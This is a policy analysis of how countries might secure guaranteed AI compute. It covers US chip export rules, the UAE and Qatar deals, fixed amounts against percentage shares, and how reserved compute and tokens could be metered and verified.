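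A standard allocation of 50,000 H100s was enough hardware for a country to train a frontier-scale model by the standards of early 2025. If the chips worked together at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. But few countries had the data and engineers to make good use of the hardware, and the rule barred approved companies from training such models in the middle tier without permission.

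These limits were never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, partly because it gave dozens of friendly countries second-tier status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) also told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' alert *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) noted that BIS still planned to issue a formal notice to complete the rescission.

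Fourteen months later, the worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS enforced it only for exports to certain groups of countries, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a place under a US arms embargo, such as China. By then, a company in Poland could buy far more than the old limit without a license.

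### Chips for the Emirates and Qatar

After dropping the rule, the Trump administration negotiated with countries individually. In May 2025, it reached a preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates that would allow the country to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Middle East AI News puts the reported figure at up to 500,000 a year, with 20 percent going directly to G42, the country's leading AI company. G42 would therefore receive up to 100,000 chips a year, and other buyers up to 400,000.

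Actual approvals were much smaller. Later in 2025 the United States authorized the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). This was 7 percent of the yearly number reported for the Emirates. The first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced it, according to the Emirati ambassador to Washington. A country that had planned its data centers around the announced number would have had much of their space unused that year.

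In July 2026 the United States largely replaced case-by-case licenses with a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register notice lets three groups receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
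- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027

Neither the notice nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), sets a number of chips, though the announcement describes the change as consistent with the 2025 agreement. In practice, approved buyers are now limited by what Nvidia and other chipmakers will sell them and how much power they can get. A hospital group or university outside the list still needs a license, or it can apply for approval, which the Commerce Department is supposed to decide on within 30 days.

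Under unusual terms, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to keep their status if they have not become US companies by the April deadline. G42, the Emirates' main AI company, may therefore have to become American to keep its easy access to chips, which would put more of the compute in the Emirates under American control. The Emirates also reaffirmed a commitment to match its own AI build-out with investment in US data centers.

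Freifeld reports that earlier licenses for G42 were contentious in Washington, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told her that the new arrangement leaves no room for such debates within the administration. This removes a source of delay for G42. But Senator Elizabeth Warren objected at once. She cited the risk that technology could reach China, as well as the business ties between G42's royal backer and the Trump family's crypto company.

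Qatar's agreement of November 2026 is closer to a national allocation because it has an official number, 300,000 chips, and an end date. At H100 performance, those chips would have a TPP of about 4.7 billion, six times the standard allocation under the Diffusion Rule. At B200 performance, they would have 10.8 billion, almost 14 times that allocation. At most 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the announcement doesn't include access to any model. The Commerce Department has agreed to authorize the exports, so Qatar has more than a cap, but it still has to find a company that will sell it the chips.

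Dow Jones combines Qatar's 300,000 chips with 200,000 for Israel, but the two numbers differ in kind. Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. This commercial plan gives the Israeli government no claim to the chips if the partners change their minds.

### Reserved capacity as a commercial product

Companies can already buy a guaranteed amount of inference. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Guaranteed Capacity, which lets business customers secure compute for one, two or three years, with larger discounts for longer terms (Quartz, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would sell it until the current allocation ran out and planned to offer it again later. TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* explains that the predictable revenue helps OpenAI pay for more data centers. Eligible customers can use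 the capacity through several cloud providers, according to Feedbagel's summary of the company's announcement, *OpenAI Launches Guaranteed Capacity for Reliable AI Compute Access*.

Cloud companies sell a similar product called provisioned throughput. On Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, a customer reserves units of capacity, and the number of tokens each unit can process per minute depends on the model. The customer pays for the units whether or not it uses them. A customer who pays by the token pays nothing when idle, but may have to wait or get slower answers when demand is high.

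A government could use such a contract to make a national allocation by reserving the capacity, dividing it among ministries and firms, and paying for whatever they left unused. This would guarantee the country a minimum amount of compute, which neither the Diffusion Rule nor the Gulf chip agreements did. The three-year limit is short for a government that wants to build public services on a model, but it may be long in a field where the best model changes every few months. Because OpenAI sells a limited amount at a time, a country that applies late may have to wait for the next round.

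The contract should also specify what happens when the provider runs short of compute. A guarantee is worth most if the provider has to slow service to its other customers first and pay a penalty if it still can't deliver. If the only remedy is a refund, the provider could break its promise cheaply just when the country most needs the capacity.

### How many people could 10,000 chips serve?

Suppose a country reserves 10,000 chips, each chip produces 500 tokens a second at full load, and the country uses half of this capacity on average. All three figures are assumptions. The daily output would be:

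10,000 chips × 500 tokens per second × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds = 216 billion tokens

The chips could serve 10.8 million people if each person used 20,000 tokens a day, enough for several long conversations. That number would fall to 10,800, or about one person per chip, if each person ran AI agents that used 20 million tokens a day. Four or five agents would produce that many tokens if each wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock.

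The result depends heavily on the model's speed. A large frontier model might produce far fewer than 500 tokens a second on each chip, especially if users want quick answers. The table shows how the result changes with speed and with the share of capacity in use.

| Tokens per second per chip | Average use | Tokens per day | People at 20,000 tokens | Agent users at 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
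| 500 | one half | 216 billion | 10.8 million | 10,800 |
| 500 | one third | 144 billion | 7.2 million | 7,200 |
| 100 | one half | 43.2 billion | 2.2 million | 2,160 |

It may be optimistic to assume that one country would use half of its capacity on average. A country can do this without making people wait only if demand in the busiest hour is no more than twice the daily average. A developer with customers worldwide can serve Europe when it is night in California, but most countries have only one or a few time zones, and their office workers stop at about the same time. If peak demand were three times the average, the country could use only a third of its capacity. It could raise this share by running agents at night on work that isn't urgent, such as scanning government software for flaws, or by selling unused hours back to the provider.

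The calculation also leaves out the tokens that the model reads. Chips process these faster than they generate new ones, but an agent that repeatedly reads a large set of files can still use a lot of capacity.

Prices suggest that 500 tokens a second may be too high for the strongest models. At the $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic set for Project Glasswing, 216 billion tokens would cost $27 million a day. Assuming chips rent for $3 an hour, 10,000 of them would cost $720,000 a day. Part of the gap would pay for research, training and profit, but part of it is probably because the model produces fewer tokens per chip. A country negotiating for capacity should find out whether the price depends on chips or tokens, because the difference could be more than the cost of the chips.

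Under the same assumptions, one hundred licenses with a minimum volume of a billion tokens a month each would need about 3.3 billion tokens a day, which 155 chips could produce. So 10,000 chips would be far more than a hundred organizations needed at that volume, but might not be enough for a small country whose workers used agents heavily.

Suppose that in a country of 10 million people, 99 percent use 20,000 tokens a day and the other 1 percent, who run agents, use 20 million each. The 9.9 million ordinary users would need about 9,200 chips, and the 100,000 agent users would need about 93,000. A government that had reserved 10,000 chips when everyone used the model only for conversation would need ten times as many after one person in a hundred switched to agents.

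## Should the promise be an amount or a share?

A government that reserves 10,000 chips before its workers start using AI agents will soon have to ask for more. It might avoid some of these requests by negotiating for a percentage of a growing total instead. A fixed amount gives the country Q units of compute regardless of the total, T, while a fixed share, s, gives it s × T, which rises and falls with the total.

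### The arithmetic

Suppose the total is 10 million H100-equivalents and a country holds 100,000 of them, or 1 percent. On the first day, promising the number or the percentage gives the country the same amount. The table shows what the country would get under each promise if the total grew 2.5-fold a year for three years and then fell by 30 percent.

| Time | Total | Fixed amount | Fixed amount as part of total | 1 percent share |
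|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 100,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| After 1 year | 25 million | 100,000 | 0.4% | 250,000 |
| After 2 years | 62.5 million | 100,000 | 0.16% | 625,000 |
| After 3 years | 156 million | 100,000 | 0.064% | 1.56 million |
| After a 30 percent fall | 109 million | 100,000 | 0.091% | 1.09 million |

The assumed growth rate is close to the recent rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and suggests it will grow two- to threefold in 2026. Three more years at that pace are far from certain, because annual spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion. After three years, a 1 percent share would reach 800,000 if the total only doubled each year, or 2.7 million if it tripled.

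In the last row, a country with a 1 percent share loses about 470,000 H100-equivalents. A country with a fixed amount loses nothing, so everyone else absorbs its part of the loss. That hardly matters if only one country has such a promise. But suppose sixty countries each held a fixed 100,000 out of 10 million and the total fell to 7 million. They would keep 6 million between them, and all other users would drop from 4 million to 1 million, a loss of 75 percent. If the sixty countries held 1 percent each instead, everyone would lose 30 percent. If the supplier had promised 100,000 to eighty countries, it could not keep all its promises even by cutting off every other customer.

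A share is less risky for the recipient than this suggests. After three years of growth at this rate, the total would have to fall by about 94 percent for a 1 percent share to be less than 100,000. The risk of getting less than the fixed amount is therefore greatest in the first year or so.

The best argument for a fixed amount is that some needs don't grow with the world's compute. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, 100,000 chips could train a model three years from now that would take over 2 million chips today. A health service that wants to train a model to a fixed standard could therefore do so with the same number of chips or fewer. A share is better for a bank whose attackers have more compute each year. Suppliers will usually prefer to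 promise a fixed amount, because it takes up a smaller part of their capacity as that capacity grows.

### A share of what?

An agreement that promises 1 percent has to specify the total. The table shows 1 percent of several totals at the end of 2025, taken or calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Total | H100-equivalents | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold so far | 20 million | 200,000 |
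| AI chips in operation | 16 million | 160,000 |
| AI chips sold during 2025 | about 13 million | 130,000 |
| Google compute that goes to its cloud business | about 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| All compute used by OpenAI | 1.7 million | 17,000 |

The figure for chips in operation assumes that a chip starts operating three months after its sale. If it takes six months, the total falls to 12 million H100-equivalents, and the country's 1 percent shrinks by 40,000. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the sales estimates come from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Two governments could easily disagree about a number produced this way, so they would need to name who calculates it.

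A share of all installed chips works badly if the recipient imports its chips. If the total fell, the country would have to send some back, which no government is likely to do. A share of new chips avoids this. In the example above, a country that started with nothing and received 1 percent of each year's new chips would have about 1.46 million H100-equivalents after three years, or 0.94 percent of the total. It would keep them even if production then collapsed. But a country that joined in a year when few chips were made would start with very little.

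The value of a share of one developer's compute depends on how well that company does. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's, but another company may have the best model by the time the share is worth much. The agreement would also have to define which compute belongs to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so 1 percent of what they own would be worth little. Counting the chips they use would still miss those that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent. If the agreement left them out, OpenAI could reduce its total by steering customers to Microsoft.

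The capacity that a developer sells to outside customers is the total closest to what most countries want, but it is also the easiest for the developer to reduce. Suppose a developer has 2 million H100-equivalents and uses 60 percent of them to serve customers. A country with a 1 percent share of that capacity gets 12,000. A year later the developer has 4 million but uses only 25 percent for customers, because it is training a larger model and running thousands of its own research agents. The country's 1 percent is now 10,000, although the developer's compute has doubled.

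The developer may be acting in good faith, because it thinks research is a better use of its chips. The wording of the promise still matters because research agents run on inference. A share of all the developer's inference would include the capacity those agents use, but a share of inference sold to customers would not. The supplier government could have the same effect by reserving capacity for its own agencies and leaving it out of the total.

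A country can protect itself by accepting a smaller percentage of a broader total. In the example, 0.6 percent of all the developer's compute is also 12,000 at the start, but it rises to 24,000 after a year. The developer could object that it would have to disclose how much compute it has and, in a year when most of its chips went to training, take the country's growing share from a shrinking pool for customers.

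### The 50 percent rule for China

The United States adopted a similar ratio in January 2026, but to limit sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the default refusal of exports to China with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

The limit applies separately to each model of chip. An exporter must show that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the TPP of the same chip shipped to customers for use in the United States. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders. Meeting these conditions gets an application reviewed but doesn't guarantee approval, so the ratio sets a maximum for exports but no minimum.

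The rule sets the limit at half of American sales, but it covers only older chips, and American buyers had largely moved on to newer ones. The think tank CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, which put the limit at 850,000. Including AMD's comparable chip raised it to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) expected little further growth, while *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, expected the limit to rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first and then level off. On either forecast, the limit would eventually work much like a fixed amount, whereas a limit of 50 percent of all American purchases of AI compute would have kept rising with every new generation of chips.

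The government can also change the ratio at any time. CNAS regarded the rule more as a description of current policy than as a firm constraint, because the administration could rewrite it or approve sales above the limit.

The approvals soon came close to the estimated limit. The Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to a congressional committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong until it gave permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

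In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. She gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also describes a halt by the company, not a repeal of the rule.

### New Zealand's fishing quotas

New Zealand has used both kinds of promise to allocate fishing rights. In October 1986 it gave fishing businesses permanent, tradable rights to catch a set weight of a species each year in a given area. According to Connor's *Initial Allocation of Individual Transferable Quota in New Zealand Fisheries*, the holders were entitled to full compensation if the government reduced the total catch. The government planned to adjust the total by buying and selling these rights at market prices.

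The government first bought 15,700 tons of annual quota for NZ$42.4 million, or about NZ$2,700 a ton, and imposed cuts of another 9,500 tons, according to Mace and Sissenwine (1992), in *ITQs in New Zealand*. Much of the money may have been wasted, because businesses held claims to more fish than they had recently been catching. Over the next few years, the government sold or leased out extra quota for some species, but it failed to buy quota back when scientists recommended smaller catches. The system brought in more money than it cost only because the government put off these purchases.

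On April 1, 1990, facing a large bill, the government redefined each quota as a percentage of the year's total catch. After that, a cut in the total automatically reduced every holder's tonnage, and the government no longer had to buy anything. In exchange for the fishing industry taking on this risk, the government froze the rate of the fees it charged quota holders for five years. It also agreed to return the proceeds, which had been about NZ$20 million a year, to the industry as compensation for cuts.

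In the early 2000s, the fisheries ministry had records on the condition of 60 to 70 percent of stocks, and about 80 percent of those were at or near their target levels, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia. The change to percentages may have helped by making cuts cheaper, but these figures don't isolate its effect from the rest of the system's.

A supplier country that promised dozens of allies permanent fixed amounts of compute could face the same problem in a shortage. It would have to buy back or break some of its promises, and switching to shares at that point would probably cost it something too.

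The comparison has limits, though. Catching too many fish this year leaves fewer to breed, whereas using a chip today doesn't reduce next year's supply. New Zealand got into difficulty because some catches had to fall, but the world's compute has been growing quickly. A fixed amount of compute is therefore more likely to become too small for the recipient than too expensive for the supplier. New Zealand's percentages also had a clear meaning because the government set an official total for each stock, and world compute has no such total.

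### Combining an amount with a share

An agreement could promise a fixed amount or a share of the total, whichever is greater. In the example, a country with a floor of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a 1 percent share would get 1.56 million after three years of growth. If the total instead fell from 10 million to 7 million in the first year, the country would still get 100,000.

This is the best arrangement for the recipient and the most expensive for the supplier, which has to cover the losses and share the gains. The supplier would probably ask for a lower percentage or a ceiling in return. The table shows some possible compromises, all starting from 100,000 and a total of 10 million.

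| Formula | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater of 100,000 and 1% | 250,000 | 625,000 | 1.56 million |
| The same, with a ceiling of 500,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Greater of 100,000 and 0.5% | 125,000 | 312,500 | 781,250 |
| 100,000 plus 0.5% of growth in the total | 175,000 | 362,500 | 831,250 |

The formula in the last row gives the recipient more as soon as the total rises, while a floor with a 0.5 percent share gives it no more until the total has doubled. Another option is to apply the percentage to the average total of the past three years. A sudden fall in the total would then reduce the recipient's allocation gradually, which would help a ministry that had already planned its services. But in a period of rapid growth, the average lags far behind the current total. After three years in the example, the average would be about 81 million,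 so the recipient would get only about half of what 1 percent of the current total would give.

Governments can also set both an amount and a share, and apply whichever limit is lower. In March 2026, US officials considered adding a fixed limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company to the 50 percent rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Washington had approved ten companies, which together could then have bought at most 750,000 H200s, less than the estimated 890,000 that the 50 percent rule allowed. Officials don't seem to have applied the fixed limit to every company, because the approvals that the congressional committee listed included 150,000 chips for Tencent.

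### Shares of licenses

License counts can also be fixed or proportional. As Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to about 200, a country with five fixed places would have fallen from 10 percent of the program to 2.5 percent, while one with a 10 percent share would have grown from five places to 20.

But a fixed number of licenses may serve a country well for longer than a fixed number of chips. A country with 40 large hospitals and 12 power companies will have about as many in three years, even if each one uses the model far more.

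A developer can also easily change the total number of licenses without changing how much access anyone gets. It could double the total by giving each department of a company its own license. If it put a restricted model on general sale, the number of licensed organizations might rise from 200 to hundreds of thousands, and a 10 percent share would no longer mean much.

Shares of licenses are especially awkward when the total falls. If a country has 100 licenses and loses 30 percent of them, 30 organizations lose the model altogether. If it loses 30 percent of its compute instead, all 100 can keep using the model, but they have to use it less or wait longer for answers.

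An agreement could promise a fixed number of licenses and a share of the developer's compute for the license holders to use. Suppose a country has 100 licenses and 0.1 percent of the compute of a developer that has 2 million H100-equivalents. Its license holders would have 2,000 H100-equivalents, or an average of 20 each. If the developer's compute doubled, the average would rise to 40. If it fell by 30 percent, the average would drop to 14, but no organization would lose its license.

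## How is use metered and checked?

A country with 100 licenses and 2,000 H100-equivalents of reserved compute could check the licenses against a list of organizations. The compute would be much harder to check, because the chips are in someone else's data center and the country sees only the model's answers. The supplier can count every token but may not know who finally uses them. The table lists the main records the two sides could rely on.

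| What the record counts | Who keeps it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Developer and licensed organization | Shared logins, unused accounts |
| Active users | Developer | How much work each user gives the model |
| Tokens | Developer or cloud provider | Compute behind each token, quality of the answer |
| Throughput (tokens per minute) | Cloud provider | Quality of the answer |
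| Chip-hours | Data center operator | Whether the chips did useful work, and for whom |
| Chip shipments | Exporter and customs agencies | Where the chips go after delivery |
| Chips on site | Inspector | Anything before or after the visit |
| Chip location | Whoever runs the location check | Who is using the chip |

### Accounts, users and limits

Suppose a ministry assigns 10,000 seats, and in one month 6,000 people log in, 1,500 of whom use the model on most working days. The allocation looks fully used if the agreement counts assigned seats, but counting active users would show the ministry that it could reassign 4,000 of them. The agreement also has to define "active", because the count is 6,000 if one login a month qualifies and 1,500 if the user has to be there most working days. A loose definition would benefit both a developer that charges per active user and a ministry that has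 to defend its budget.

Identity checks vary in strength. An email address at the right domain shows only that someone controls the mailbox. With single sign-on, the employer's login system confirms each user, so an account can close automatically when its holder leaves the job. For the most restricted models, a developer might also ask for identity documents. None of these checks shows who is using the account after login, and they work poorly for software, which connects with a secret key that may serve a single analyst or an entire ministry.

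Usage limits fill part of this gap by stopping one account from doing the work of a thousand. The developer's system adds up each account's use and compares it with a daily or weekly limit. Some plans show users only the percentage of the limit they have used, so the developer could lower the limit without changing any amount stated to the customer. A license agreement meant to guarantee a certain amount of work therefore needs to state its limits in tokens or another published unit.

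### What a token meter counts

A provider that hosts a model usually records several kinds of tokens for each request:

- Input tokens are the text that the model reads, including instructions and files.
- Cached tokens are input that the model has read before. The provider stores the results of the earlier reading and reuses them, which saves most of the computation.
- Output tokens are the text that the model writes.
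- Reasoning tokens are the working that some models write before they answer. Providers generally bill them as output.

A customer can count the tokens in its input and the visible output if the developer publishes its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Reasoning tokens are harder to check because developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning. A government that pays by the token may have to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens, the largest item on the bill, unless its contract lets an auditor see the full records.

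Caching can greatly change the count. Suppose an agent sends the same 100,000-token file at each of 100 steps. The meter could show 10 million input tokens, although the model processed the file from scratch only once. At the Glasswing price of $25 per million tokens, the file would cost $250. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the total would be about $27.

Throughput and chip-hours measure capacity, whether or not anyone uses it. A customer can test throughput by sending many requests at once, but it can't count chips this way, because a fast answer might come from a few chips with little other work or from many busy ones. A contract in chip-hours therefore depends on the operator's logs, which record the chips assigned to each customer.

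### Why a token is an unstable unit

A million tokens can be worth very different amounts, even at one model's published prices. The table uses the same input price and Glasswing's price of $125 per million output tokens, without caching.

| Work | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a large program for one flaw | 990,000 | 10,000 | $26 |
| Rewriting documents | 500,000 | 500,000 | $75 |
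| Long reasoning about a short question | 100,000 | 900,000 | $115 |

A promise of a billion tokens a month could therefore be worth $26,000 or $115,000. An agreement can correct for this by weighting each kind of token. At these prices, one output token would count as five input tokens.

Weights don't solve the problem of comparing models. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Many models use only some of their parameters at a time, a design called mixture of experts. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) explains that Chinese developers have relied heavily on this design because they are short of chips. Models also differ in how many tokens they need to finish a task. The table compares two hypothetical models.

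| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 400 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens needed for one task | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Operations needed for one task | 16 quadrillion | 16 quadrillion |
| Tasks from a billion tokens | 50,000 | 12,500 |

Models A and B need the same amount of compute for the task, but B writes four times as many tokens. If the developer replaced A with B, it could deliver the promised billion tokens with about a quarter of the compute, and the country would complete a quarter as many tasks.

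Tokenizers often split text in less common languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so a Kazakh ministry might use up its tokens faster than an American agency doing the same work. A new model can also come with a new tokenizer, which changes the token count for every document.

An agreement could instead measure capacity in completed tasks. The two sides would choose a few hundred typical jobs, such as translating a ten-page form or finding a known flaw in a program, and the provider would promise enough capacity to complete the whole set a certain number of times a day. This unit would keep roughly the same meaning when the model changed. But the set would have to change as people found new uses for AI. A provider could also tune its service to the chosen jobs, so the recipient would need to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

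### Could a recipient tell if its service got worse?

Users often complain that a model has become slower or less capable, and these complaints are hard to verify. A country could settle many of them by sending its own test requests around the clock and keeping the results. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real contract would set them separately for each model.

| Term | How the recipient measures it | Possible threshold |
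|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time until the answer starts | Under 2 seconds for 95% of test requests |
| Speed | Tokens per second once it has started | At least 50 for 95% of test requests |
| Availability | Share of test requests that get an answer | 99.9% each month |
| Usage limits | Refusals while use is within the allocation | None |
| Model version | Exact version named in each response | 90 days' notice of any change |
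| Quality | Score on agreed tests | At most 3 points below the score at signing |

Latency should be measured at a percentile because an average can hide bad service. If 95 percent of requests start in one second and the rest take a minute, the average is about four seconds, although no request takes that long to start or close to it. Tests should also use the same reasoning setting each time, since a model that reasons for longer starts its answer later.

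Availability of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, while 99 percent allows more than seven hours. The contract has to specify whether a refused request counts as a failure. Otherwise, a provider short of chips could turn away a third of the country's requests and still report that the service was up.

A change of model is the hardest thing to detect. The provider could send requests to a smaller model under the same name, or compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization). Compression is a normal way to save money and often does little harm, but Chan notes that some research has found worse performance when developers compress models very heavily. The version named in the response isn't proof of which model ran, because the provider writes that too.

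Agreed tests can help detect changes in a model, but they need to be large. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of 100 tasks in January and 75 percent of a similar set in June. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of almost six points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 tasks in each set, the standard error is just over one point, and a five-point drop would be strong evidence of a change. If each task took 20,000 output tokens, the larger test would cost $6,250 at the Glasswing price, which a government could easily afford every month.

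The provider must not be able to recognize the tests, or it could give them better service than everyone else gets, so they should come from ordinary accounts at irregular times. Running the same tests from an account in the supplier country would also help. If scores fell in both places, the developer had probably changed the model for everyone. If they fell in Lisbon but not in Virginia, Portugal would have a specific complaint about its own service. Portugal should record refusals separately from wrong answers, because stricter safeguards for foreign users could lower the score of an otherwise identical model.

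### Following exported chips

When chips are exported, the exporter keeps an invoice, a customs agency records the shipment, and the data center records the chips' serial numbers. These documents can show that 10,000 chips reached a country, but the chips may be moved later.

Inspectors can visit and compare serial numbers with the invoices. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia, suggests this can be slow. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether the company had sent restricted chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials around the same time, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The United States didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026. Earlier that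 month, the company had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, as Cheong (2026) reported in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. Such a count can establish which chips a company has that day, but not how they were used the month before.

A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and measuring how long the chip takes to return a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the server were in Singapore, this would rule out Beijing, but not Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. More servers would narrow the area. The operator could add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer unless someone had copied the key. This is an inexpensive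 way to detect smuggled chips, but it can't detect customers who log in from another country.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba show why that omission matters. In January 2024, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed. In June, Apex paid up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit on rented computing power. If that is right, a Chinese company could have used the chips while every one of them stayed where customs records placed it.

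The United States blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed, citing a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorized users. It has not published the specific findings. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

For years, US export controls had mostly not covered this kind of rental. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could generally rent the same chip in Malaysia.

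The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this exception on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data center starts serving such companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the license. Owners and operators already serving them had 90 days to apply for and receive one.

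Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centers that share work over a network count together. But TPP measures the chips' capacity, not how long a customer uses them. Read literally, the rule would cover a company that rented 800 H100s for one day (19,200 chip-hours) but not one that rented 700 all year (6.1 million chip-hours). A company might also be able to stay under the threshold by renting 700 at each of several unconnected data centers. BIS is taking comments until January, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the main issues to raise.

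The US government wrote the rule to deal with chips whose location was not in dispute, which is strong evidence that location alone doesn't show who uses compute. The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, so no American regulation now assigns amounts of compute to countries in general. But BIS added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

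BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls on the whole country. A careless data center could therefore cause a diplomatic problem for a country with a national allocation, so a government that rents out its spare capacity would want to know who owns each customer.

The owner of the chips doesn't determine which model runs on them. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) point out that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. A hospital in Brazil could use a Chinese model on American chips in an American company's data center. If the supplier wants an allocation to promote its own models, it has to record which model is running as well as who owns the chips and who rents them.

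### Resale, shared accounts and distillation

A supplier that hosts its models doesn't have to worry about chips going missing, but access can still spread beyond the people it approved, most simply when they share an account. Warning signs include logins from two distant cities within an hour and prompts sent day and night. Neither proves that an account is shared, because staff travel and use remote networks, and AI agents can run overnight.

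Resale is harder to define. A software firm in Kenya might build a legal research tool on a frontier model and sell it to lawyers in Uganda. The model's developer would see only one Kenyan customer. This could be the sort of business that the allocation was meant to encourage, or it could give Uganda access that the supplier had refused. A contract could allow such products but require the firm to tag each request with a code for the end customer and its country. The firm would keep the customers' names, and an auditor could check a sample. A dishonest firm could still invent codes, so the developer would also have to compare them with payments and patterns of use.

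Distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, leaves traces mainly in the content and volume of requests. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented distillation campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them, and Anthropic has attributed large campaigns to several Chinese developers. A limit on each account does little against such networks. A thousand accounts that each collected a million tokens a day would together collect a billion. If a country's reserved chips produced 216 billion tokens a day, that would be less than half of 1 percent of the total, so the national meter would show nothing unusual.

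Developers are more likely to detect coordinated accounts if they look for ones that pay from the same source, send similar prompts or start on the same day. American developers now share information about distillation, which helps when a campaign uses several of their models. Chan warned that someone could spread harmful requests across American and Chinese models so that no single company would see the pattern.

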